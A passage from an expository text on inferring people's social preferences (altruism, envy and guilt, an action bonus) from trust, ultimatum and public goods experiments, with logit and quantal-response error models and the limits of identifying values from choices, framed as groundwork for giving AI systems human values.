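U(A) = s(πᵢᴬ − πᵢᴮ)^γ₁ + a(πⱼᴬ − πⱼᴮ)^γ₂ − α·max(πⱼᴬ − πᵢᴬ, 0)^γ₃ − β·max(πᵢᴬ − πⱼᴬ, 0)^γ₃

Here s is the weight on one's own gain from choosing A over B and a is the weight on the other player's gain. The weights α and β are for envy and guilt, as before. The exponents γ let each concern grow faster or slower than the number of points. (Anyone who wants to program this also needs a rule for negative gains, since a negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number.)

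The runner-up, with nine parameters, scored 17 points worse. Simplifying the winner cost much more than that.

| Change to the winning formula | Increase in BIC |
|---|---|
| Remove altruism | about 442 |
| Use one weight for both envy and guilt | about 233 |
| Use one exponent throughout | about 193 |
| Fix the weight on one's own gain at 1 | about 135 |

This is good evidence that altruism and a dislike of inequality are both worth including, at least for choices like these. A researcher could not estimate the two separately in a plain linear formula that gave envy and guilt a single weight on the signed gap, because πᵢ + aπⱼ − g(πᵢ − πⱼ) is only a weighted sum of the two payoffs. A revised version of the study widened the search to 526 formulas and again selected one with seven parameters.

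It is much less clear how well the winning formula generalises. Stanley and colleagues ranked the formulas on the same responses they used to fit them and held out no games for testing. The BIC penalty discourages needless parameters, but it does not test whether a formula predicts new choices. The score also combines the students' choices with their predictions of other people's choices, so the winner partly reflects what students believe about one another. Because students met the same partners again, some of their generosity may have been intended to benefit themselves in later rounds.

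The search covered only preferences over final payoffs, so it left out an action bonus, reciprocity and universalisation. It could hardly have tested universalisation, because every choice was made in a dictator game. The apparent altruism in the winning formula could be a concern for what would happen if everyone chose the same way.

The exponents are especially worrying outside the range of the data. For the average student, the exponent is 0.83 on their own gain and 1.34 on the other player's. Concern for the other player starts out far weaker than self-interest but grows faster with the stakes. Leaving envy and guilt aside, someone with the average parameters would care more about a stranger's gain than an equal gain of their own once about 190 points were at stake, but the largest gain in the experiment was only 4 points.

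### What each formula implies in a new game

Wang and colleagues hoped that people's consistency across similar games would reveal regularities in K. Whether a regularity appears depends on what the formula holds constant when the game changes. The next table shows how players would make other choices if their parameters were just large enough to make them repay in the original trust game. The exception is the moralist, who is risk-neutral and does not repay at any κ below 1.

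| Choice | Bonus for repaying, K = $16 | Altruism, a = 1.1 | Envy and guilt, α = β = 0.55 | Universalisation, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay in the original game | Repays | Repays | Repays | Keeps |
| Repay with all payoffs ten times larger | Keeps | Repays | Repays | Keeps |
| Give up $15 of $40 so that a stranger gets $45 | Keeps | Gives | Keeps | Gives |
| Give a stranger $1 or destroy it | Indifferent | Gives | Destroys it | Gives |
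| Accept $10 when the proposer keeps $30, or leave both with nothing | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

A Charness–Rabin player with c = 0.7, d = 0.5 and no reciprocity makes the same choices as the altruist in every row.

The action bonus is the least informative formula outside the original game. It stays at $16 when the cost of repaying rises to $150, and it gives no guidance when there is nothing to repay. An engineer would have to decide which actions in each new setting deserve a bonus and how large it should be, although the measurement was meant to provide most of that information.

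The envy and guilt formula can explain why people often reject lopsided offers, which plain altruism cannot. But it gets the fourth row badly wrong, because the machine would destroy the dollar rather than leave the stranger one dollar ahead. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment in which more than 90% of people preferred to give the dollar away. They also cite a game in which choosers decided whether they or another person would get a sum of money, and about a sixth strictly preferred to give it away. The Charness–Rabin formula cannot explain this preference, because the total and the lowest payoff are the same whoever gets the money, and the chooser's own payoff is higher if they keep it.

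Asking the same subjects several of these questions would help rule out formulas before anyone builds one into an AI system. The envy and guilt parameters in the table do not fit someone who repays and also gives the stranger $45. No single formula in the table fits someone who does both and also rejects the $10 offer.

The formulas differ more when more people are involved. An altruist adds up everyone else's gains, whereas the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps between one player and the others. Suppose a machine can spend $1 to give each of a million people one cent, for a total of $10,000. An altruistic machine would do so even if its weight on other people's money were only 0.001. A machine that uses the Fehr–Schmidt formula with α = β = 0.55 and has more money than everyone else would not, because spending the dollar narrows the average gap by $1.01, which is worth only about 56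 cents to it.

Public goods games offer some evidence on whether an altruistic formula or the Fehr–Schmidt formula is closer to human behaviour. Capraro and Halpern report that people contribute more when the group is larger, even if each contributed dollar returns the same amount to every member. An altruist would do this because each contribution benefits more people. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the guilt weight needed to sustain contributions does not depend on group size, so the formula gives no clear reason for the increase.

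## Separating social preference from error

All of these formulas assume that a choice shows what a person prefers. But some people misread the instructions or do the sums wrong, and some would choose differently if asked again an hour later. Counting every choice as a preference mistakes these errors for values.

Economists usually separate social preference from error by structural estimation. They specify an explicit model of utility, beliefs and error, then find the parameters that best fit the observed choices. The error model strongly affects the estimates, and in the trust game it can change the estimate of the action bonus K by tens of dollars.

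### Logit choice

The most common error model is logit choice. Someone choosing between actions A and B, with utilities U(A) and U(B), picks A with probability

P(A) = exp(λU(A)) / [exp(λU(A)) + exp(λU(B))]

The precision λ measures how strongly choices follow utility. At λ = 0 a person chooses at random, and as λ grows she picks the better action almost every time. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(λ[U(A) − U(B)]), so only the difference in utility matters. Precision is expressed per unit of utility, such as per dollar. If λ is 0.1 per dollar, she picks an action that is $10 better 73% of the time. If λ is 1 per dollar, she picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices for the same $10 difference.

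*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces this type of model to psychology experiments in which people judged which of two lights was brighter. People rarely made mistakes when one light was much brighter, but were close to guessing when the two were nearly equal. The model reproduces this pattern by adding a random shock to the value of each option and assuming that the person picks the option with the higher total. A particular bell-shaped distribution of shocks gives the logit formula. The shocks can represent mistakes, but they can also represent unmodelled differences between people in risk aversion, envy or altruism, so a low λ does not prove that people were confused.

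For the second mover in the trust game, repaying is worth 25 + K and keeping is worth 40. If q is the probability that she repays, the logit formula becomes

ln[q/(1 − q)] = λ(K − 15)

With 31 of 46 repaying, this gives K = 15 + ln(31/15)/λ, where ln(31/15) is 0.726.

| Precision λ, per dollar | Action bonus K |
|---|---|
| No error | $15.00 |
| 1 | $15.73 |
| 0.1 | $22.26 |
| 0.01 | $87.59 |

Researchers normally fit such models by maximum likelihood. For each pair of values for K and λ, they add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the formula gives to the choices people made, and they look for the pair with the highest total. Here the total is 31 ln q + 15 ln(1 − q), which peaks at −29.04 when q is 31/46. Every row of the table except the first reaches this peak, as does every other pair on the same curve. Data from more subjects would locate the curve more precisely but would not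 show which point on it is right, because one frequency cannot identify two parameters.

It still puts a lower limit on K. With K = 0, the formula never makes repaying more likely than keeping, however low λ is, because error only moves the probability of repaying towards 50%. So if the true repayment rate is above 50%, K must be above $15. (If second movers had chosen at random with equal probability, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 15 would have occurred about 2.6% of the time.) The 29% repayment rate under full anonymity can be explained without a bonus, since a selfish player with λ of about 0.061 per dollar would produce it. A K of $14.08 and a λ of 1 would fit that rate equally well.

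### When the other player makes errors too

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey extended logit choice to games in 1995. In their quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players choose better actions more often than worse ones and correctly anticipate how often the others err. QRE approaches a Nash equilibrium as the errors vanish.

The second mover has no need of this, because she already knows what the first mover did. The first mover has to allow for the second mover's repayment rate q. If p is the probability that he passes, his condition is

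K₁ = 10 − 15q + ln[p/(1 − p)]/λ

This equation adds one term to the earlier indifference equation, and the term depends on the first mover's own behaviour. If first movers pass more often while q stays the same, K₁ now rises, as a measure of their values should. The pooled data give a K₁ of −$0.23 at λ = 1 and −$1.33 at λ = 0.1.

When both players choose at once, each player's probabilities depend on the other's. In the bridge game, suppose waiting earns the robot a bonus of half a point and λ is 1 per point. Let r and p be the probabilities that the robot and the person wait. Then

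r = 1/[1 + exp(−(1.5 − 3p))]

p = 1/[1 + exp(−(1 − 3r))]

A solution is a fixed point, a pair of probabilities that satisfies both equations. One can find it by guessing p and applying the equations repeatedly. If p starts at 0.5, the first equation gives r = 0.5, and the second then gives p = 0.378. Using this new p in the first equation gives r = 0.591 and then p = 0.316, and further repetitions converge to r = 0.667 and p = 0.269.

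Without the bonus, both would wait 43% of the time at this precision, so the bonus makes the robot wait more and the person wait less. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, the same bonus left the robot's behaviour unchanged and raised the person's rate of waiting to one half. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey prove that in asymmetric matching pennies, raising a player's own payoff from an action makes that player choose it more often. Their proof uses much weaker assumptions than logit, and experiments with that game show the same effect.

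### Varying the payoffs

Varying the cost of repaying, c, makes it possible to separate K from λ. The log-odds of repaying are λ(K − c), so plotting them against c gives a straight line with slope −λ that crosses zero at c = K.

Suppose the experimenters had run a second trust game in which repaying cost $25. If 30% repaid there, λ would be 0.157 and K would be $19.61. If 60% repaid, so that the extra $10 hardly mattered, λ would be 0.032 and K about $37.70. The more steeply repayment falls as the cost rises, the more precisely people are responding to costs near their bonus, and the less of their behaviour is noise.

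Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002), in *Private costs and public benefits*, used a public goods game to separate social preference from error. In each of ten versions of the game, 32 students each divided 25 tokens between themselves and a group account. Groups had two or four members. A student earned 5 cents for each token she kept. For each token she contributed, she got back 2 or 4 cents and every other member of her group got between 2 and 12 cents. The experiment varied these two returns separately. In an ordinary public goods game they are equal, so raising the return makes contributing both cheaper and more useful to others. Students saw no results between decisions, and a ten-sided die picked the one version that counted for payment, which left little room for reciprocity or strategy.

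Their main model is the altruism formula, with the weight a applied to everyone else's money. If n is the group size, s the return to oneself and e the return to each other member, contributing one more token changes utility by

s − 5 + a(n − 1)e

This expression doesn't depend on what the others contribute, so the researchers did not need to know the students' beliefs. They put it into the logit formula, with 26 options instead of two, and fitted both parameters to all 320 decisions. The estimated altruism weight was 0.10 (standard error 0.01). They report noise as μ, the inverse of λ, and estimated it at 19 cents (standard error 3 cents), which gives a λ of about 5.3 per dollar.

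The table gives the average number of tokens contributed in six of the ten versions, with the model's predictions. The last column gives the predictions when altruism is set to zero and the noise is kept at its estimated level.

| Group size | Return to self | Return to each other member | Contributed | Predicted | Predicted for noisy selfish players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4¢ | 12¢ | 14.5 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
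| 4 | 4¢ | 4¢ | 10.6 | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 4¢ | 6¢ | 11.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 4¢ | 2¢ | 10.7 | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 2¢ | 6¢ | 7.7 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 2¢ | 2¢ | 4.9 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Across all ten versions, students contributed 10.4 tokens on average. Selfish players with this much noise in their choices would have contributed 8.4. The evidence for altruism therefore comes almost entirely from how contributions change when other people stand to gain more, rather than from the fact that people contribute. Equilibrium inversion would do badly here because it allows for no error. It would treat students who contribute some tokens and keep others as indifferent between contributing and keeping a token, and the altruism weight that makes them indifferent ranges from 0.06 to 0.50 across the ten versions.

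Goeree and colleagues also fitted a "warm glow" model to the same data. In this model, contributing a token is worth a fixed amount however much it helps anyone, which makes warm glow equivalent to the action bonus K. The model fitted worse than altruism, with a log-likelihood of −1020.2 against −1011.3, and when they put both into one model, the warm-glow term was statistically insignificant. The Fehr–Schmidt formula gave an odd envy parameter of −0.22, meaning that students who were behind were pleased when others earned more.

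The noise estimate also includes error caused by the formula itself. In each pair of rows in the table, a contributed token produces the same total for other people, but in one row a single person gets it and in the other it is split among three. The linear model therefore predicts the same contribution for both rows, but students gave more when the total went to one person. This difference counts as error in the linear model, though a model with diminishing concern for larger totals captured some of it.

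These estimates do not carry over to the trust game. Someone with an altruism weight of 0.10 would see repaying as a net loss of $13.50, and with a λ of 5.3 per dollar she would almost never repay. Yet two thirds of the second movers did. They may have been responding to the first mover's kindness, which has no counterpart in an anonymous group account. Precision per dollar may also be lower when more money is at stake, and in the public goods game even the most expensive mistake cost only 75 cents.

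### How much rests on the error model

The limit on K derived above, that a repayment rate over 50% requires a bonus of more than $15, depends on the logit formula. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) proves that, with enough freedom in choosing the error distribution, a QRE can fit any frequencies in any single game, provided that every action has some chance of being played. This holds even if the errors must average zero and be independent across actions, and it also holds if they must have the same distribution for every action but may be correlated.

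A construction from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, easily adapted to the second mover, shows how error alone can look like a social preference. Suppose she is completely selfish but misjudges the value of repaying. She overestimates it by $16 with probability 31/46 and otherwise underestimates it by $33.07, so her errors average zero. When she overestimates it, repaying seems to be worth $41 to her, which is more than the $40 she gets by not repaying. She therefore repays 31/46 of the time, the same rate as the people in the data, even though she has no social preference.

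Haile and colleagues conclude that a researcher can learn nothing about unknown payoffs from choice frequencies in a single game without restricting the errors further. They consider this limit unimportant for most laboratory work, where the experimenter sets and therefore knows the payoffs. It matters for equilibrium inversion, because the bonus is an unknown part of the payoff.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey reply that nobody should take such contrived errors seriously. They define a *regular* QRE as one in which every action has some chance of being chosen, probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, raising an action's payoff makes it more likely to be chosen, and players choose better actions more often than worse ones. These conditions make the theory testable. In one asymmetric matching pennies game, only a sixth of the possible combinations of choice frequencies satisfy them.

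| Assumption about error | What a 67% repayment rate implies for K |
|---|---|
| None, and everyone has the same K | Exactly $15 |
| Logit with a known λ | 15 + 0.726/λ dollars |
| Regular QRE | More than $15 |
| Any errors that average zero | Nothing |

The third row's assumption, that better actions are more popular, seems the most defensible for the trust game. With three or more options, it can fail for ordinary reasons, for instance if people are very unsure what the worst option is worth and quite sure about the others. It is hard to see why the assumption would fail when people choose between two known sums of money. But it gives only a lower limit, so an engineer who needs a number has to use the second row and find λ.

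Finding λ by varying the payoffs requires that λ stay the same when the payoffs change. If every new game had its own λ, each would add one equation and one unknown, so there would always be more unknowns than equations. Haile and colleagues point out that most applications of QRE estimate a new λ for each treatment. They also cite work suggesting that the size of the errors varies with the scale of the payoffs.

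One alternative to logit is a power rule, which makes errors proportional to the stakes. The odds of choosing A over B are [U(A)/U(B)] raised to some power. For a selfish second mover, a power of 1.95 gives a repayment rate of 29%, the same as logit with λ at 0.061. If all the payoffs were ten times larger, the logit player would repay about once in 10,000 games, while the power-rule player would still repay 29% of the time. An experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt, cited by Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, favours the power rule, because choices became no less variable when stakes rose from several dollars to several hundred.

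Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, devised a test that assumes the error distribution is the same in every game but doesn't assume its form. With two actions, the test checks whether people choose an action more often in games where its payoff advantage is larger. With three or more, it checks a set of inequalities linking payoffs and choice frequencies around every cycle of games.

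In one test of quantal response equilibrium (QRE), 96 students played card-matching games with three actions. The four games differed only in one player's payoffs, and each session used between two and four of them. The test rejected QRE for the pooled data, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All of the violations came from the player whose payoffs changed between games. Separate tests for each student rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 at the 5% level. The other 67 results support QRE less than they seem to, because on average each student's choices violated about 42% of the inequalities that QRE implies, and many of these violations were too small or too uncertain to be significant.

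A rejection can have several causes, because the test also assumes that players are risk-neutral and that the data come from a single equilibrium. Allowing for risk aversion made little difference. The utilities are also purely monetary, so a student with a social preference might fail for that reason. Still, the pooled result is a reason not to fit one λ to a whole population and then read K off the curve. QRE is much more plausible if each person can have their own error distribution, but this requires many decisions from each person, and each second mover in the trust game made only one.

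### Measuring confusion directly

Some experimenters have tried to remove the reasons for kindness and see how much cooperation is left. They have mostly used public goods games, where it is very hard to tell error from kindness. A selfish player's best choice is to contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that, so every mistake a selfish player makes looks like generosity.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, had people play ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Keeping a token earned its owner 1 cent, and contributing it earned everyone in the group half a cent. In a second condition, Andreoni kept the same game but paid people by rank, from 95 cents for the highest earner in the round to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the way to do best, but cooperation could no longer make the group as a whole richer.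 In a third condition, Andreoni told people their rank but paid them in the normal way, to check whether knowing one's rank was enough to change behaviour.

| Condition | Share of tokens contributed | Players contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.1% | 27.8% |
| Normal pay, rank shown | 22.8% | 43.3% |
| Paid by rank | 12.6% | 74.5% |

Andreoni attributes contributions under rank pay to confusion, and the drop from the second condition to the third to kindness. The difference between the first two conditions could come from either. If cooperation is measured by the number of players who contributed anything, averaged over the ten rounds, kindness accounts for 43% of it and confusion for 33%, with 23% undetermined.

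Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last. One-shot experiments, including the three that supplied the trust game data, have only a first round. The second mover's decision is much simpler than the decision in a public goods game, so she is less likely to misunderstand it, but nobody ran a matching control to test this.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the other players with computers in one condition. In the human condition, 20 students played in groups of four for ten rounds. In the computer condition, each of 32 students played with three computers. The students knew they were playing with computers whose contributions were fixed in advance, and they saw the computers' total contribution before each decision. A contribution therefore helped no one else, and it cost the student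 half a cent per token.

Students with human partners contributed 52.8% of their tokens, and students with computer partners contributed 28.6%. If contributions in the computer groups reflect only confusion, then confusion accounts for 54% of contributions among humans. Over the ten rounds, contributions fell from 46% to 14% in the computer groups but only from 62% to 51% among humans. Houser and Kurzban infer that people were learning the game and that their social motives hardly faded, whereas Andreoni had suggested that cooperation declines because kind people become frustrated with free riders.

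Payment by rank can overstate confusion, because its complexity may confuse people who would have understood the normal game and because any real selflessness under it counts as confusion. Playing with computers probably makes the incentives clearer than usual, which would understate confusion. But it could also overstate confusion if students give to a computer group to save the experimenter money, to avoid looking greedy, or because they don't believe the instructions. Both experiments still attribute a third to a half of cooperation to confusion, which makes it hard to dismiss.

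A computer condition can also supply the missing λ. Contributions there benefit no other person, so the altruism weight drops out and the contribution rate depends only on precision. Applying the logit formula to Houser and Kurzban's averages gives a noise level of about 9 cents in the computer condition, and assuming the same noise in the human condition gives an altruism weight of about 0.37. This figure is rough and probably too high, because the human groups stayed together for all ten rounds and a selfish player might contribute early to encourage the others. A version of the trust game in which second movers "repay" a computer would give a direct estimate of λ at stakes of $15. Such repayments would reflect either error or some motive unrelated to the other player's welfare.

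### What behaviour alone cannot settle

All of these methods rely on assumptions beyond the observed choices, such as a formula for error or a premise about what people want when their partner is a computer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable.

They describe a person by two parts. The reward function gives the value of each action in each situation, and the planner turns that reward function into behaviour. Logit choice with a given λ and perfect rationality are both examples of planners. An observer sees only the behaviour. The first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour in question.

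This problem differs from that of estimating two parameters from one frequency. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more games, or better chosen ones, would add nothing. Asking people what they want does not obviously help either, because their answers are also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions.

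A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Scientists do this all the time, and it usually defeats results of this type. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They then give three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply produces the behaviour.
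- The person is perfectly rational, and the only thing she values is doing whatever she in fact does.
- The person always picks the worst option, and what she values least is whatever she in fact does.

Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so a program for the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. A few extra lines turn a program that generates the behaviour into any of the three absurd explanations, so these are always among the simplest available. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, because it would have to specify details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway people's judgement of prices. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but do not prove it. The argument also holds only for programming languages in which the extra lines are few, as they are in ordinary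 languages.

Reversing the reward function is the most troubling case. Utility enters the logit formula only as the product λU, so changing the sign of both λ and every utility leaves the predicted choices the same in every game. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a second mover who likes money and repaying, and usually picks what she prefers, from one who hates both and usually picks what she hates. The two explanations are almost equally simple. If the first is true, a machine that adopted the second and competently maximized the reversed utilities would do the opposite of what she wants.

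An assumption that λ is positive, or that people prefer more money to less, rules this out. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a reasonable preference or a mistake, and observation cannot establish them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise would solve the problem, but this is too strong in general because many human errors are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann consider weaker assumptions more promising, and mention a method that starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it using the data.

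Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. In the paper's example, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and be judging the odds from the cards, or she may want to lose to Bob because she is attracted to him, and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand. She calls either way. Seeing whether her decision procedure used the cards or Bob's manner would show which outcome she wanted. But one would need to know which parts of the procedure represent the cards and which represent Bob, and identifying those parts in a human brain is itself hard.

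The laboratory estimates still have some value despite the theorem, because some of the assumptions behind them are much weaker than others. Few would dispute that students in a paid experiment want more money, or that they choose a better option more often than a worse one. Those two assumptions are enough to conclude that selfishness and error alone cannot explain a repayment rate above 50%. To estimate a figure such as $15.73 or $22.26, researchers must also assume a particular shape for the error distribution and a value for λ, and the evidence so far that one λ fits different people and stakes is poor.

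## Accounting for beliefs and differences between people

Estimates such as $15.73 and $22.26 rest on the assumptions that every second mover has the same bonus for repaying and that only chance errors make some of them repay and others not. The 67% repayment rate could also mean that everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, or that people differ in how much they value repaying.

| What the 67% reflects | What it implies for the action bonus K |
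|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent and randomises | $15 for everyone |
| Everyone has the same bonus and sometimes errs | More than $15 for everyone, by an amount that depends on the precision λ |
| People differ and do not err | At least $15 for two thirds, at most $15 for one third |

If people differ, the average bonus could be almost anything. If the people who repaid have a bonus of $16 and the others have none, the average is $10.78, which is less than the cost of repaying. If the bonus is $100 instead of $16, the average is about $67.

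Varying the cost of repaying can separate K from λ when everyone is alike, but it cannot separate errors from differences between people. Suppose nobody errs and people's bonuses follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean K̄ and scale s. The share of people whose bonus is larger than the cost c is then

1 / [1 + exp(−(K̄ − c)/s)]

This is the logit formula with 1/s in place of λ. A population of people who differ but never make mistakes would therefore repay exactly as often, at every cost, as a population of identical people who often make mistakes.

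Observing the same people choose more than once shows whether people differ from one another or each person's choices vary from round to round. If everyone repays 67% of the time, independently in each round, then over two rounds 45% of people will repay twice, 44% once and 11% never. If two thirds of people always repay and one third never do, nobody will repay just once. The second movers in the trust game data each chose only once, so their choices are compatible with either account.

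### Inferring envy from rejected offers

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt built differences between people into their model of envy and guilt from the start. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), show how rejections in the ultimatum game reveal a responder's envy parameter α. Suppose the sum to be divided is 1 and the proposer offers a share s of less than half. If the responder accepts, she is behind by 1 − 2s, so her utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If she rejects, both players get nothing and her utility is zero. She therefore rejects when

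α > s/(1 − 2s)

The threshold is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for an offer of a quarter and (1/3)/(1/3) = 1 for an offer of a third. A responder who rejects a quarter but accepts a third must therefore have an α between 0.5 and 1. Her guilt parameter β doesn't affect these choices because she is never ahead.

The share of responders who reject each offer shows how many have an α above the threshold for that offer. The researcher doesn't need to know responders' beliefs, because responders have already seen the offer when they decide. The method assumes that responders make no errors and that they reject because they dislike being behind. The implied minimum α is also very sensitive to the size of the offer when offers are close to half. Rejecting 40% implies an α above 2, and rejecting 49% implies an α above 24.5.

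Fehr and Schmidt chose four types of people whose behaviour would match the ultimatum game evidence. The last column follows from the threshold formula.

| Share of people | Envy α | Guilt β | Smallest offer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 30% | 1 | 0.6 | 33% |
| 10% | 4 | 0.6 | 44% |

These numbers also fit what proposers do, if proposers know how many responders would accept each offer. A selfish proposer who offers a quarter of the total succeeds 60% of the time and gets 45% of the total on average. Offering a third raises that average share to 60%, and offering 44%, which everyone accepts, lowers it to 56%, so the selfish proposer offers a third. By the same calculation, a proposer with a β of 0.25 offers 44%, and one with a β of 0.6 offers half. That puts 70% of offers between 40% and 50% of the total. Of the 875 offers that Fehr and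 Schmidt collected from earlier experiments, 71% fell in that range.

The match is impressive, but offers are weak evidence about β. A selfish proposer who believes nobody accepts less than half will also offer half. Even when proposers' beliefs are correct, every β above 0.5 leads to the same offer, so we cannot tell 0.6 from 0.9 in this game. The difference would matter in other choices, because someone who is well ahead will give up $1 to give the other person 50 cents only if her β is at least 0.67.

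Averaging over the distribution can also be misleading. The average α is 0.85 and the average β is about 0.32. If everyone had these values, responders would accept an offer of a third and reject one of 30%, and nobody would repay in the trust game with $40 at stake, because repaying requires a β of at least 0.5. With the four types, 40% of people would repay. That is still well below the share who did (31 of 46), but it is compatible with the 4 of 14 who repaid under full anonymity.

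Using average preferences fails even more clearly when responders compete. Suppose a proposer makes one offer to five responders, and one of those who accept is chosen at random to receive it. If all five had the average α and β, they could hold out for as much as 16% of the total. But if one of them is selfish and accepts anything, the others cannot prevent an unequal outcome by refusing, and Fehr and Schmidt prove that the only equilibrium offer is zero. With their four types, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five responders has no envy. In the one such experiment they discuss, 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero by the fifth round. A researcher who inferred each responder's α from such a market would conclude that hardly anyone minds getting less than others.

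### The dispute over the four types

Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study in why the field should tighten its standards. They objected, among other things, that the ultimatum game data do not determine Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, and that Fehr and Schmidt had changed it in three later papers about contracts between employers and workers. Those papers assume that 60% of people are selfish and that 40% have an α of 2 and a β of 0.6. Binmore and Shaked complained that Fehr and Schmidt treated the model's numbers as open to revision whenever they turned to new data.

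In *On Inequity Aversion*, Fehr and Schmidt (2009) replied that they had never said the ultimatum data singled out one distribution. They said they had picked one that was consistent with the data, as a first and "rather crude" test of whether the same numbers could fit other games. They explained that they had reduced four types to two because the contract games have several stages and players who don't know each other's type, and solving them took 10 to 20 pages of appendix even with two types. They said they had used the same two types in all three papers, which were not meant to test the theory. In *Blaming the Messenger*, Eckel and Gintis (2009) also defended Fehr and Schmidt. Binmore and Shaked answered in a rejoinder that neither reply disputed any of their facts.

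The reply is a fair defence of a modelling exercise, but it involves conceding that many distributions fit the ultimatum data and that Fehr and Schmidt chose theirs partly for convenience, which is what matters for measuring values. The simplification also changes the model's predictions about rejections, as the threshold formula shows.

| Offer | Accepted with the four types | Accepted with the two types |
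|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 60% |
| 30% | 60% | 60% |
| 35% | 90% | 60% |
| 42% | 90% | 100% |

With two types, a selfish proposer gets 60% of the total on average whether he offers 40% or nothing. In the experiments Fehr and Schmidt collected, only about 4% of offers were below 20% of the total.

The two-type model did better at predicting averages in the contract games. In one of them, an employer could promise a bonus and then decide whether to pay it. The model predicted an average wage of 15.0, which matched the experiment, and an average effort of 5.4, compared with an observed 5.2. It predicted an average bonus of 6.2, but the observed average was 10.4. Individual employers fitted the types much less well. Fehr and Schmidt report that many paid a bonus between nothing and an equal split, and that some paid for a given level of effort in one round but not in another. Such a model can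 be useful for forecasting what a group will do, but it does not establish that 40% of the group have a β of 0.6.

### What first movers expect

Whether a first mover's trust is evidence of kindness depends on what he expected to get back. Van Leeuwen and colleagues ran six trust games that show how much this matters. Each player got 30 points if the first mover did not invest. For each game, the table gives the chance of repayment a selfish, risk-neutral first mover would need to invest, the average guess of the repayment rate, the actual rate and the share of subjects who invested.

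| If repaid, each gets | If not, first and second mover get | Chance needed | Average guess | Actual rate | Invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20, 80 | 33% | 23% | 27% | 44% |
| 60 | 20, 80 | 25% | 30% | 35% | 56% |
| 70 | 20, 80 | 20% | 42% | 51% | 62% |
| 50 | 10, 90 | 50% | 19% | 18% | 18% |
| 60 | 10, 90 | 40% | 24% | 25% | 35% |
| 70 | 10, 90 | 33% | 31% | 40% | 46% |

An equilibrium analysis assumes that players' beliefs match the actual rates. At the actual rate in the last game, investing earned 34 points on average, against 30 for not investing. Selfishness could then explain why some players invested, but the 54% who didn't must have had a further motive, such as a strong dislike of being behind. If we use the players' average guess instead of the actual rate, investing was worth only 28.6 points. Selfishness can then explain why most players didn't invest, but the 46%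 who did must have had a further motive. Changing the assumed belief by nine percentage points therefore changes which players' behaviour is evidence of a social preference.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore used each subject's own guesses. After choosing in a game, subjects guessed what percentage of the other people in the room would take each action. A quadratic scoring rule reduced their pay by the square of the error, so someone who cared only about her average earnings would do best by stating her true expectation. The experimenters paid subjects for their choices in one randomly selected game and for a guess in another, so subjects had little reason to use a guess as insurance against a bad outcome.

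Asking for beliefs has its own problems. A scoring rule of this kind can lead risk-averse people to misstate their beliefs, and a separate lottery task classified 83% of the subjects as risk-averse. Subjects might also adjust their guesses to justify a choice they have just made. Asking may also change behaviour. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite three studies of public goods games, of which one found that asking lowered contributions, one that it raised them and one that it had no effect. Even so, their model fitted the choices better with the stated beliefs than with the actual rates. Using the actual rates also made a group of subjects who had seemed indifferent to being ahead appear to enjoy it.

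*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) shows theoretically that two groups with identical values can behave in opposite ways. It models a prisoner's dilemma in which each player puts a weight *a* on the other's payoff. Each player knows her own weight but must form a belief about the other's, and that belief may be wrong.

Suppose two cooperators get 75 points each and two defectors get 30 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator gets 80 and leaves the other with 20. If a player thinks her partner will cooperate with probability q, she cooperates when

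q(55a − 5) + (1 − q)(50a − 10) ≥ 0

With a weight of 0.15, she cooperates if q is at least 43%. If everyone in a population has this weight, universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, because if everyone expects either one, everyone does it. A researcher who saw one such population cooperate and another defect would wrongly conclude that the first was kinder. This can happen when the loss from cooperating with a defector (10 points here) is larger than the gain from defecting on a cooperator (5 points).

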